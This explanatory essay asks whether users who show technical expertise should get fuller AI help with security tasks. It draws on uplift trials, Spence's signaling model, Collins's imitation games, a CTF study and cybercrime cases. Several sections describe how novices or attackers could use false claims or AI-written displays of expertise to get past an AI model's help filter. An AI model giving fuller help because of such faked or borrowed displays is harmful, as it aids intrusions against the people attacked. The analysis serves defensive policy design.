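# Demonstrated expertise as a signal in AI security requests, and who gains most from AI hacking help

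## Background: hacking help, four kinds of user, and uplift

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude help people with computer security. They explain how attacks work, look for flaws in code and, in newer products, run security tools themselves. Much of this help is dual-use, meaning the same answer can help someone protect a system or break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a scheme to give vetted security workers fuller help, uses the example of a user asking a model to find the vulnerabilities in some code. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could let someone make software do what its owner never intended.

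Very different people could send that request in the same words. A professional tester might send it because a client wrote the code and wants to know its weak points. A student might have a lab exercise due. A novice criminal might have copied the code from a poorly secured server and hope to break into the shop that runs it. An experienced intruder might have taken the code from a company's network and want to get further in. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar request, to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. It could be a routine check or the first step of a breach, and they conclude that the request alone does not reliably reveal the sender's intent.

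The overlap extends well beyond one phrase because defenders have to study how attackers work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking how a "persistence mechanism" works, which is the means by which an intruder keeps access to a machine after, for example, a reboot. Defenders who want to remove such a mechanism and attackers who want to build one both ask this question. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders preferential access to AI, similarly pairs writing malware with writing security tools, and staying hidden in a network with detecting someone who is hiding there.

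The model usually cannot check who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts this and suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message, then looking for the reply that works best across all of them. Choosing a reply is then more like setting a policy than making a decision about one person. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage with the answer or because everyone else benefits so much. Applying this method requires some idea of who sends a given message and what an answer would change for each of them.

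### Basic security terms

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, describes it as trying to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". NIST, the US standards agency, says in its glossary entry on *penetration testing* that most tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities, since several together can give more access than any single one. Only permission distinguishes a tester from a criminal attacker, and a technical question rarely contains proof of it.

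An exploit is a piece of code or a method that turns a vulnerability into something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an exploit into stages and illustrates them with an old flaw in PHP, a programming language common on websites. Security analysis explains how careless error handling could let the program write outside its allotted memory. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real, in this case by making PHP crash. The exploit gives an outsider a command line on the server. A proof of concept is useful to a defender, who can run it again after the repair to check whether the flaw is gone.

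Proofs of concept vary a good deal in how useful they are to an attacker. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts grade them from 1 to 4, with higher grades for those that left less work before a real attack. They then asked two AI models to write working exploits with and without the proofs. With grade-4 proofs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without them. With grade-3 proofs, it succeeded on 17 of 24, compared with 14 without them. MiMo V2.6 Pro gained more from grade-3 proofs (from 11 to 18) than from grade-4 proofs (from 21 to 26). So "dual-use" covers both requests whose answers are nearly an attack and requests whose answers leave the attacker most of the work.

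Reverse engineering software means working out what a program does from the compiled file that the computer runs, without the source code its programmers wrote. Analysts use it to learn what malware would do to a victim, and attackers use it to find a way into ordinary products. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists it among the abilities the company made available to vetted defenders.

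A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a hacking exercise on a deliberately vulnerable system. The solver recovers a secret string, called the flag, as proof of success. Students and professionals practise on CTFs, and researchers use them to measure hacking ability in people and AI systems.

### Four kinds of user

People who ask for hacking help can be sorted by their skill at the requested task and by their purpose. Defenders want help for authorised testing, protection or study, and attackers want it for unauthorised intrusion.

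| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | A professional penetration tester or malware analyst | An experienced intruder, perhaps in a criminal group or a state agency |
| Novice | A student, or the owner of a small firm who has to secure its server | A beginner who depends on attack tools that others wrote |

Novice attackers have long been called "script kiddies". Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, recall that such attackers used to need malicious code from more skilled programmers even to exploit publicly known flaws. Novice defenders get less attention but are easy to find. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, though many contained attack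 terminology. Linder and colleagues also count help for defenders with limited expertise as a benefit in its own right, because a correct answer to a hard question gives them something that would otherwise take specialist knowledge.

Both distinctions are simplifications. Somebody who has run corporate networks for twenty years may be a novice at reverse engineering. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-step scale for attackers alone, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of institutions with strong cyber capabilities. Amazon's safety policy concerns a "moderately skilled" attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work, who doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table. Researchers also draw the line between novice and expert in different places, so "novices" in one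 trial may be more capable than "novices" in another.

Expertise shown in a conversation is evidence about the user's row in the table, but whether help does good or harm depends mostly on the column.

### Uplift

"Uplift" is the usual word for what AI adds to a person's abilities. For a particular task and a person of skill *s*, it is

U(*s*) = P(success | skill *s*, with AI) − P(success | skill *s*, without AI)

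where P(success) is the chance that the person completes the task. "Without AI" does not mean without any help. The right comparison is the person's best alternative, which may include search engines, textbooks and existing hacking tools. Amazon's policy has this in mind when it speaks of material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The natural way to measure U is a controlled trial: some participants get the model, others do not, and researchers compare how the two groups do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, quotes a description of uplift studies in just these terms.

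The name "uplift" is slightly misleading, because U can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call it a misnomer because some trials find that access to AI does not improve performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label for much the same reason.

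Suppose that a novice completes some hacking exercise 10% of the time alone and 28% of the time with a chat assistant. The uplift is 18 percentage points. An expert who goes from 80% to 85% on the same exercise gains 5. (The starting levels are invented. The two differences match estimates for the easiest exercise in a trial by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, whose uplift estimates were mostly not statistically significant.)

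The choice to measure uplift by subtraction affects how the novice and the expert compare. As a ratio, the contrast looks even larger, because the novice's chance of success becomes 2.8 times as large while the expert's barely changes. Counting failures reverses the ranking, because the novice's failure rate falls by one fifth, from 90% to 72%, while the expert's falls by one quarter, from 20% to 15%. All three measures are valid, but percentage points translate directly into extra successes, 18 for the novice and 5 for the expert per 100 attempts, and extra successes are what an attacker's victims or a defender's employer would notice.

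Task difficulty also limits U. An expert who already succeeds at a task 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points, however good the assistant is. On a much harder task, the same expert might start at 10% and have much more to gain, while a novice fails with or without help and shows no uplift. A claim that experts gain little therefore applies only to particular tasks.

U also leaves out two kinds of uplift that Murray and colleagues separate from the rise in an attack's chance of success: "volume uplift", the ability to launch more attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. An expert whose success rate hardly changes might still attack twice as many targets in a week, so speed should be measured separately.

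A model's own test score is easier to obtain than results from a trial with people, but it doesn't measure uplift. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of exercises by itself. The novice from the example may still reach only 28% with its help, because they ask the wrong thing, cannot tell a bad answer from a good one, or get stuck carrying out the advice. The expert already solves 80% without the model and gains a few points by using it. A model score of 70% is compatible with an uplift of 18 points, 5 points, or zero, because it contains no information about how people do without the model and very little about how well they use it.

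A biology trial shows that a person using a model can score differently from the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an uplift of roughly 12 percentage points, and on some tests the assisted novices did better than the models alone. In hacking, AI working alone has sometimes done better than people using it. Sperisen and colleagues report that people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work almost never solved the harder CTFs in an earlier trial, while an AI agent, which runs tools and carries out the steps itself, later solved every one in under an hour. Part of that difference comes from newer models, and part comes from the agent doing most of the work itself.

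### Two claims about expertise

Anyone can type "I am a penetration tester", whether or not it is true. Anthropic says such a statement may make a borderline request more credible, but warns that people use false ones to persuade the model to give harmful help. Demonstrated expertise shows in what the user writes or shares, such as a precise question about an unusual error or a half-finished tool of their own that mostly works. The claim is that this is harder to fake than a job title, because producing it takes much more effort for people who lack the skill than for people who have it.

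A separate claim holds that people who can show such expertise gain least from the help. Much of the AI industry's safety planning rests on a similar idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of leading developers, finds that almost all of the companies' current thresholds concern help that lets people with little training do what used to take specialists. It suggests that highly skilled attackers may get less immediate value from these tools, though they "could also be capable of great harm". But in the models that Murray and colleagues built, neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gain more, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a large CTF competition in which experienced teams benefited most.

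Both claims bear on an expertise filter, a rule that gives fuller help to users who appear expert and less to those who do not. If experts gain least, this filter seems perverse, because it reserves the fullest help for the people whose results change least and withholds it from the student and the small-firm owner, who would gain most. In the example, it preserves the expert defender's 5-point improvement but loses the novice's 18-point improvement.

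But the same figures favour the filter when the users are attackers. Refusing the beginner prevents the 18-point gain, while a skilled intruder who gets through gains only 5 points. On this reading, it matters less that expertise is poor evidence of good intent, because the filter's worst mistakes are to let through attackers who could nearly manage without help.

Which consideration weighs more depends on how many people of each kind send the request and how much good or harm each success does. Linder and colleagues argue that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the risk often lies with a few highly capable groups. Five extra points for an intruder inside a hospital network could then outweigh eighteen for a beginner who would have defaced a website. If experts gain more than novices, the filter gives its largest benefits to everyone in the top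 row of the table, including the skilled intruder.

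## What shown expertise proves that a job title does not

Employers hiring strangers have much the same problem as an AI model answering strangers. Employers cannot see how good an applicant is, and anyone can claim to be good. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when something employers can see, such as education, will separate better workers from worse ones. It has to be easier for the better workers to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

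Spence's example has two groups of workers, whose members are worth 1 and 2 to an employer. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everybody else, so reaching *y\** raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't get that much education if it costs them more than 1 (*y\** > 1), and the more productive workers will if it costs them less than 1 (*y\**/2 < 1). Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

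For an AI model that gives fuller help to people who appear expert, the same condition is

cost(expert) < value of access < cost(novice)

Suppose fuller help is worth 10 units of effort to anyone who gets it. Typing "I am a penetration tester" takes almost no effort, so experts and novices both gain about 10 by typing it, and the claim doesn't distinguish them. Now suppose a convincing display of expertise takes an expert 1 unit, to describe the problem properly, and a novice 40, mostly in study. The expert gains 9 overall, while the novice would lose 30 and does better to go without the fuller help. The display therefore separates experts from novices, because 1 < 10 < 40.

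With these numbers, a much smaller display would still separate the expert from the novice. Suppose the effort falls in proportion to the size of the display for both people. Anything more than a quarter of the original display is enough, because a quarter would take the novice 10 in effort, which is exactly what access is worth. In theory, asking for more than that only makes experts do extra work. Spence finds the same with education, where raising the required level, *y\**, hurts the productive group and doesn't affect the other group. In practice, whoever reads the display will make mistakes, so some margin is sensible.

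Even so, the condition is easier to break than the gap between 1 and 40 suggests. A novice who expects to make 50 from extortion will put in 40 worth of effort to get help with it. Novices also only have to study once, so one who puts in 40 learning to sound like an expert, and then sends five requests worth 10 each, ends up 10 ahead. A display that takes fresh work for every request is therefore a better signal than one that people can learn once and repeat. The figure of 40 also assumes that novices write their own messages, but AI can do some of the writing. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that AI writing made freelancers' job applications far less informative to employers in the market it studied.

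### Signals and by-products

Most experts who ask an AI model for help are probably not trying to prove anything. They mention the software version and the exact error because they want a useful answer. Spence allows for this when he writes that someone who acquires an education "need not think of himself as signaling". A security expert who learned the trade years ago, for a job or out of curiosity, can now mention the right details with almost no effort. Those details may even save time, since vague requests tend to get vague answers.

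Expertise that shows incidentally in a request is good evidence as long as nobody has a reason to fake it. If users learn that technical detail gets them more help, some will add it for that reason. An expert's message will look the same as before, but more of the messages that resemble it will come from people trying to impress.

A message that shows expertise is stronger evidence about its sender than a message that shows none, because experts have no particular reason to display what they know. Someone with twenty years' experience may paste in some code and type "what's wrong with this?" Suppose that half of all senders are experts, and that 60% of experts and 5% of novices write a detailed first message. A detailed message then comes from an expert 92% of the time, but an AI model that assumed every plain message came from a novice would be wrong about 30% of the time.

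A job title is rarely a by-product of asking a technical question, because people usually state their job on purpose.

### Three ways to show expertise

Fluent knowledge of tools is the easiest kind of expertise to notice. A user might mention that Ghidra, a free program for reverse engineering, has misread a function's arguments, or ask how to stop the network scanner Nmap from pinging each machine before it scans. Somebody who uses these programs every week writes such sentences without effort. But a novice can learn the vocabulary fairly easily from public manuals and tutorials and reuse it in every later request, or can copy a sentence from a forum. So fluency shows little more than that the writer has probably spent time around the work or around people who talk about it.

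Judging people by demonstrated expertise also misses those who do the work in other ways. A self-taught administrator may have written scripts that do most of what a standard tool does without ever learning the tool's name. People writing in a second language usually keep the names, which barely change between languages, but a reader may mistake their awkward sentences for confusion about the subject.

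A precise question is harder to produce than a job title. Suppose a user asks why a test crashes version 2.3 of a program but not version 2.4, given that the faulty function looks the same in both. To write that, someone had to run the test on both versions, notice the difference and rule out the obvious explanation. Most of that work has to be repeated for each new problem. The question proves that somebody got that far and understood where they were stuck, though the sender may have taken it from a discussion site or a more skilled friend. Follow-up questions are awkward for a sender who did, because they would have to go back to the source if the AI model asked what happened with version 2.2.

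Many of the people this test wrongly excludes are competent at something else. A network engineer who has to examine a suspicious program may not know which of its many oddities matter, and will then ask a question as vague as a beginner's.

Prior work can be the hardest evidence of expertise to produce, but also the easiest to copy. A half-finished scanner or a page of notes on a malware sample may represent weeks of skilled work, but public code collections hold many such examples, and pasting one into a chat takes seconds. In Spence's terms, the novice's signaling cost is 40 for writing the tool and close to 0 for borrowing it, and the lower figure is the one that matters. Shared work proves that its author had skill, but not that the sender is the author. An AI model can explore that by asking why the code handles an error in an odd way, or what the sender would change to make it run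 on another system. The author can usually answer at once.

Some of the best-qualified people can show the least of their work. A professional tester's contract may forbid sharing a client's code or results, and a malware analyst may work on samples that an employer keeps private. An experienced intruder who has copied a company's code isn't bound by these restrictions.

### Talking like an expert and doing the work

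A person can sound like an expert without being able to do the work. From the mid-1990s, the sociologist Harry Collins spent about ten years among physicists who study gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that take enormous instruments to detect. He learned to discuss the physics with them over lunch but could not do the calculations or help to build the instruments. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the ability to talk in this way interactional expertise and the ability to do the work contributory expertise. They argue that a person can come to understand a practice from its language alone, by spending long enough among people who practise it, although nobody learns to do the work that way. They also make a bolder conjecture, which they accept may be wrong, that in any test that uses only language, the best talkers would be indistinguishable from people who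 do the work. When an AI model assesses a user's expertise from a chat, it is usually relying on language alone.

Collins and Evans tested their ideas with imitation games, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. Collins (2016) describes one such game in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*. A gravitational-wave physicist sent the same seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one of them. Seven could not tell which, and the other two picked the wrong person.

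The game's rules helped Collins pass. As Collins and Evans acknowledge, the game had no mathematical or personal questions and relied on editing to remove obvious signs of style. An AI model can ask any question. More importantly, Collins passed after nearly a decade among these physicists, far longer than most people would spend to get an answer about hacking. The result therefore supports the claim that expert talk is hard to fake, but it also shows that such talk does not prove an ability to do the work.

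Other games suggest that passing as a member of a group depends on immersion. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, which covers the early games on colour blindness, found that people well socialised in a group's language could not be told apart from its full members, while people without that background could. When Collins and Evans ran games with blind and sighted players, the blind were far more successful at passing as sighted than the sighted were at passing as blind (86% against 13%, by Collins's figures). Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk with blind people. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) note that some players in that experiment took several roles, although the analysis treated their results as independent. Their redesigned game, in which judges read descriptions of crossing a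 street and decided one at a time whether each was genuine, also gave evidence that people pick up a group's unspoken knowledge through immersion.

Collins ran a second physics game about a decade after the first, and it shows how much depends on the judge. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) had nine people answer eight new questions, then mixed up the 72 answers and asked several groups to mark each one from 1 ("does not know" the physics) to 4 ("knows" it). The highest possible total for each person was 32.

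| Who answered | Average total from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average total from two ordinary social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists saw a clear gap between people who knew the field and people who did not. The social scientists gave everyone roughly the same mark. Two physicists from another university, who worked in optics and particle physics, did only a little better, and one of them marked almost at random. If AI models are like human judges here, a model that is weak at reverse engineering will be poor at recognising who is good at it, no matter how well it detects a confident tone.

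The third row of the table describes scientists who specialized in other fields. They attended seminars by gravitational-wave researchers and worked down the corridor from them, but gravitational-wave specialists still placed them close to the social scientists. An AI model that expected every security professional to sound expert in every branch of security would misjudge many of them in the same way.

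Expert talk also goes out of date. Collins marked the physicists' answers too, and was sure they had got one wrong, on a question about building detectors underground. Collins expected an explanation based on changes in the air, which had been the accepted one when Collins was close to the field. The physicists had since found that this effect was small and that ripples in the ground mattered more. A defender who once knew security well and returns to it after ten years in management might sound wrong in the same way.

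Some facts about experts can't be learned from their writing. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection whose claims most physicists had stopped believing, published a paper that looked respectable. The sociologist Harry Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because physicists already knew not to take Weber seriously. Nearly twenty years later, the paper passed a large preprint server's automated screening. The physicists had relied on what they knew about Weber, which was not in the paper.

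Even a very good question does not prove that the person asking it could do the work. Collins and Evans reproduce an argument between Collins and Barry Barish, who directed the American gravitational-wave project LIGO. Barish said that a small prototype had already reduced noise to nearly the level required, and that the full-size detector would gain the rest from its greater length. This sounded decisive, but Collins, who could not do a calculation in the field, asked whether the prototype had been using "power recycling", a configuration that the larger machine would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the change could bring new noise, though of a kind he considered routine engineering. Collins had invited readers to stop before the reply and work it out themselves, to check whether they understood as much as a clear explanation had led them to feel. An AI model can make a similar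 check by giving part of an answer and seeing whether the user knows what comes next.

Security also has people who, like Collins, can discuss a field fluently without being able to practise it. A journalist who has covered ransomware for ten years, or the manager of a team of testers, may be unable to carry out an intrusion. Uplift depends on skill in the particular task, and by that standard they are novices. So people who can show expertise don't always gain the least from help. Some know exactly what to ask for but could never have built it, and AI help might change their results a great deal.

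### What users wrote in a hacking competition

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, recorded what people of different skill levels typed to an AI assistant. They ran a 24-hour CTF at a university, with 17 new challenges, and gave 41 participants a chat assistant built on Claude models. Thirty-eight of them used it, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages. Most participants were undergraduates. By their own ratings, 22 had little or no expertise in the subjects of the challenges, 16 were intermediate and 3 were expert.

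The study's main figures compare people by their experience of using AI for security challenges, not by their security skill. Participants with more of this experience used recognised prompting strategies, such as working through a challenge with the assistant in logical steps, at a rate of 66%, compared with 23% for those with less. They succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for the less experienced group. The least experienced AI users also ran into more errors, and their conversations contained 91% of the cases in which the assistant's safety restrictions interfered. One of these users had asked for a target's social security number.

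The evidence on the effect of security skill itself is thinner. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six conversations from teams with intermediate and high scores and noted that knowledgeable players stated what they thought was going on, including guesses and partial findings, and supplied facts the assistant could not otherwise have had, such as the relevant part of a tool's output. One strong team wrote that "there appears to be intentional delay in server ping response". A weaker team pasted in output with much less explanation. When players ran out of knowledge, they asked for the same explanation again or typed requests like "give the flag".

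The same marks of expertise appear in a precise question, and it is useful to have examples from a real competition. But six conversations are a small sample, and the reviewer already knew the answers to the challenges. The study also did not test how often an AI model reading the messages would sort the players correctly.

An AI model that judged people by their first few requests could easily have mistaken a strong player for a beginner. The most common approach among all players was to hand over the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". The stronger teams were especially likely to do this early in the competition, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later broke their tasks into smaller pieces. Lower-scoring teams and people with less experience of AI instead started with specific questions about a particular command and later asked broader ones such as "What should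 I try next?"

It could also have mistaken a beginner for an expert, because the assistant supplied much of the technical content. Players typically ran whatever command it suggested and pasted the result back, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions after looking at them. The reviewer thought some players did little more than pass text between the assistant and the computer. After twenty exchanges like that, a conversation is full of error messages and tool output, and little of it is evidence of what the user knows. Technical detail is better evidence in a user's first message, before the AI model has suggested anything, than in the tenth.

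Individual players' AI experience also did not always match their security skill. Of those who reported little security expertise but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of the three people with at least intermediate security expertise and little AI experience, two solved one challenge or none. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate how a filter that judges expertise by prompts might mistake a capable defender who is new to chat assistants for a beginner. It might also mistake an enthusiast for a professional if the enthusiast has used AI for dozens of puzzles.

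Past CTF participation was a poor predictor of who would do well. Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended at most two CTFs before, and four of those eight had never attended one, but seven of the eight rated their subject knowledge as intermediate or better. A competition record is a credential, like a job title, and a filter that relied on it would have passed over most of the best players. In this respect, shown expertise is fairer to people who learned on their own.

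### Skill and intent

The analysis so far covers only whether a user is skilled. Whether the user is an attacker also matters when an AI model decides how much help to give. In Spence's condition, showing expertise took the expert little effort because of skill, which expert attackers have too. Here is what each kind of user gains or loses by sending each signal, using the same numbers as before.

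| User | Types a job title (costs 0) | Shows expertise (costs 1 or 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert defender | +10 | +9 |
| Expert attacker | +10 | +9 |
| Novice defender | +10 | −30 |
| Novice attacker | +10 | −30 |

The job title draws no line at all. Shown expertise draws one between the experts and the novices, and leaves a defender and an attacker together on each side of it. Spence anticipated this in a footnote: the cost of a signal can be lower for people with one ability and have nothing to do with another, so a signal that works for some jobs may be useless for others. To separate people by intent, an act would have to satisfy a different condition:

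cost(defender) < value of access < cost(attacker)

Learning Ghidra well is no easier for an honest person than for a dishonest one. If expert attackers and expert defenders write the same messages equally often, reading one doesn't change the odds that an expert is an attacker rather than a defender. Shown expertise could still change the overall odds of bad intent, but only if attackers make up a different share of experts than of novices.

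An attacker might reveal their intent in other ways. For example, the user may target a system that belongs to someone else or ask how to avoid the police. These clues are in the content of the request, and a skilled attacker is probably better than a beginner at leaving them out.

Some time after hiring, employers in Spence's account also learn how productive a worker is, and they correct their beliefs about what education is worth as a signal. An AI model gets some feedback about skill, because a user who claimed to know the subject may turn out not to understand the answer, but it gets very little about intent. If someone uses the help to break into a company three weeks later, the conversation won't show it. A provider could therefore go on mistakenly believing for a long time that expert-sounding users mean well.

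Criminals use shown expertise to choose their colleagues, which is fairly direct proof that people with bad intent can have it. Darkode was a forum for cybercriminals that the FBI dismantled in July 2015. A US Attorney had described it as the most sophisticated English-speaking forum of its kind. According to the US Justice Department, a candidate needed an invitation from an existing member and then had to present the skills or products they could bring to the group. Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2017), in *Darkode*, studied a leaked database of 4,788 of the forum's discussion threads, in which 344 would-be members introduced themselves. A candidate who could describe malware they had written would have met the skills requirement easily. If they sent the same description to an AI model with a question about the code, they might look like a malware analyst.

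Darkode's members did not think skill was enough, either. Holt and Dupont (2018), in *Exploring the factors associated with rejection from a closed cybercrime community*, found that members turned away applicants whose involvement with the hacker community and the criminal market seemed too risky. Members looked at a newcomer's connections and history to judge whether that person might endanger the group, which is a question about intent. Requiring an invitation served the same purpose, since somebody inside already knew the candidate.

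Even these checks didn't stop the FBI from infiltrating the forum's membership, or somebody from leaking the database that researchers later studied. The criminals could examine an applicant's skills, ask others about the applicant and wait for a sponsor, yet they still admitted people who were working against them. An AI model usually has only the requester's words. The comparison is limited because the forum attracted people who already wanted to join a criminal market, so we can't use it to estimate how many skilled people outside it are attackers.

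In a more recent case, the job titles were real. BlackCat's operators supplied other criminals with ransomware, software that locks or steals a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money, and took a share of the proceeds. In December 2025 two Americans, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, pleaded guilty in federal court in Florida to conspiring to commit extortion with it. Goldberg had managed incident response at a security company, helping organisations recover from attacks, and Martin had worked as a negotiator for ransomware victims. According to the Justice Department, they and a third man from the same industry attacked several American organisations in 2023, agreed to give BlackCat's administrators 20% of any ransom, and collected about $1.2 million from one victim.

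Either man could have truthfully given his job title in a chat. Each could presumably also have shown the expertise that goes with it by asking fluent, precise questions about how ransomware behaves on a company's network, because that was his daily work. The case is evidence that such people exist, but not of how common they are. It also shows that verifying job titles is not enough, since a call to either man's employer would have confirmed that he was a security professional.

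Asking for proof of the system owner's permission would have worked better. A tester hired by a company can easily show its written authorisation. Goldberg and Martin would have had to forge an authorisation for each organisation they attacked, and an AI provider that called the owner would have discovered the forgery.

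## Whether AI lets a novice sound like an expert

In the earlier example, a display of expertise separated experts from novices because a convincing one took a novice 40 units of effort. Suppose a second AI model now writes the display, and the novice's effort falls to 2. Fuller help is still worth 10, and the display still takes the expert 1 unit of effort. The novice gains 8 by sending the display and the expert gains 9, so both send it. Spence's condition no longer holds, and the display no longer separates them.

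In practice, only some novices will bother to use AI to sound like experts. In the earlier example, half of all senders were experts, only 5% of novices wrote a detailed first message, and experts sent 92% of the detailed messages. If AI help raises the share of novices who write one to 20%, the experts' share of detailed messages falls to 75%. If novices write them as often as experts do, it falls to 50%, the same as the experts' share of all senders, so the detail no longer helps an AI model identify experts.

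Asking for a longer display of expertise would not solve this, because a model can write six pages almost as easily as one. If effort grew in proportion to length for both people, a display six times as long would take the novice 12 units of effort and the expert 6, and only the expert would find it worthwhile. With a model's help, the novice's effort would stay near 2, and the first people to give up would be experts who write their own messages.

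A model that can write an expert's question can often answer it too, in which case the novice doesn't need to persuade a second model. Imitating an expert is useful only if the model that writes the question is less capable than the one the novice wants to persuade, or if it will help with the wording but not with the attack.

### What happened to job applications

The best measurements of this effect come from Galdin and Silbert's study of coding jobs on Freelancer, an online marketplace where people bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to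 complete the job. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the correlation between this signal and ability was 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

After language models spread, how well a proposal was tailored to the job no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish it. Among proposals written with the marketplace's own AI tool, workers tended to have put less effort into the better-tailored ones.

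Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because more able workers tended to charge more, which counted against them when employers had little else to judge them by.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same marketplace after the AI tool arrived in April 2023. Freelancers used the tool for about 17% of all proposals. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it most helped people whose earlier proposals had been poorly tailored. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant privately, fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which proposals had used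 it. Freelancers may have written some of the proposals in this second group with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the tool arrived.

Employers turned to work histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and the marketplace's reputation score, which summarises a freelancer's past work there, rose by 22%. This may have been a poor substitute, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also favours established workers over capable newcomers.

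Even so, Cui and colleagues found no evidence that overall hiring, wages or job completion changed in the five months after the launch. Weaker freelancers could have replaced abler ones without changing the hiring totals, but then more jobs would probably have gone unfinished. The signal clearly lost much of its value to employers, but the evidence that they made worse choices as a result comes mainly from the simulation.

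### What carries over to security conversations

Two of these findings probably apply to an AI model that judges users by what they write. First, AI helped the weakest writers most, and in security those are the people that requiring a display of expertise is supposed to exclude. Second, honest writers also lost out. If a model learned to discount polished technical requests, it would also discount those from professionals who wrote their own.

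But job proposals are easier to imitate than good technical questions. The job advert contains most of what a tailored proposal needs, and Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how closely the important words in the two texts matched. A novice has no similar template for asking why a test crashes version 2.3 of a program but not version 2.4. A second model can provide the vocabulary, but someone still has to run the test or make up the result. Making it up can defeat the purpose, since the answer will then be about a problem the novice doesn't have. So AI should weaken fluency as evidence of expertise more than it weakens precise questions, at least until the novice has an agent that can run the test.

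Bidders on Freelancer also had more incentive to sound expert than most AI users do. An average job attracted 51 bids, and bidders knew the employer would compare them. Most people who ask an AI model a technical question don't know that sounding expert might get them a fuller answer. Imitation would probably be rare when a provider first introduced an expertise filter and become more common as users learned about it.

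### Tests in which novices pose as experts

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright tested imitation more directly in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026). In 2023 they asked 343 people to write pitches for a job or a new business, both in a field they had worked in and in one they had not. A data scientist, for instance, also had to apply for a job as a management consultant. Each person wrote without ChatGPT first and could then use it to improve the pitch. Evaluators who had hired or invested in the field each read eight pitches, knowing which ones had AI help, and estimated the chance that the writer had real experience.

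The evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher, and those pitches were more alike. On average, the evaluators gave writers a 45% chance of being experienced, with or without ChatGPT. But they found it harder to tell which writers were experienced when the pitches were written with ChatGPT. Screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure, although the increase in the plain squared error was too small to detect.

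One reason the effect was so small is that the evaluators could barely recognise expertise from a short pitch in the first place, so they had little accuracy to lose. Across the whole experiment, they put the chance that the writer was experienced above 60% for 36% of pitches by experienced writers and 32% of pitches by inexperienced ones. Even without ChatGPT, their average squared error was about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50%" every time.

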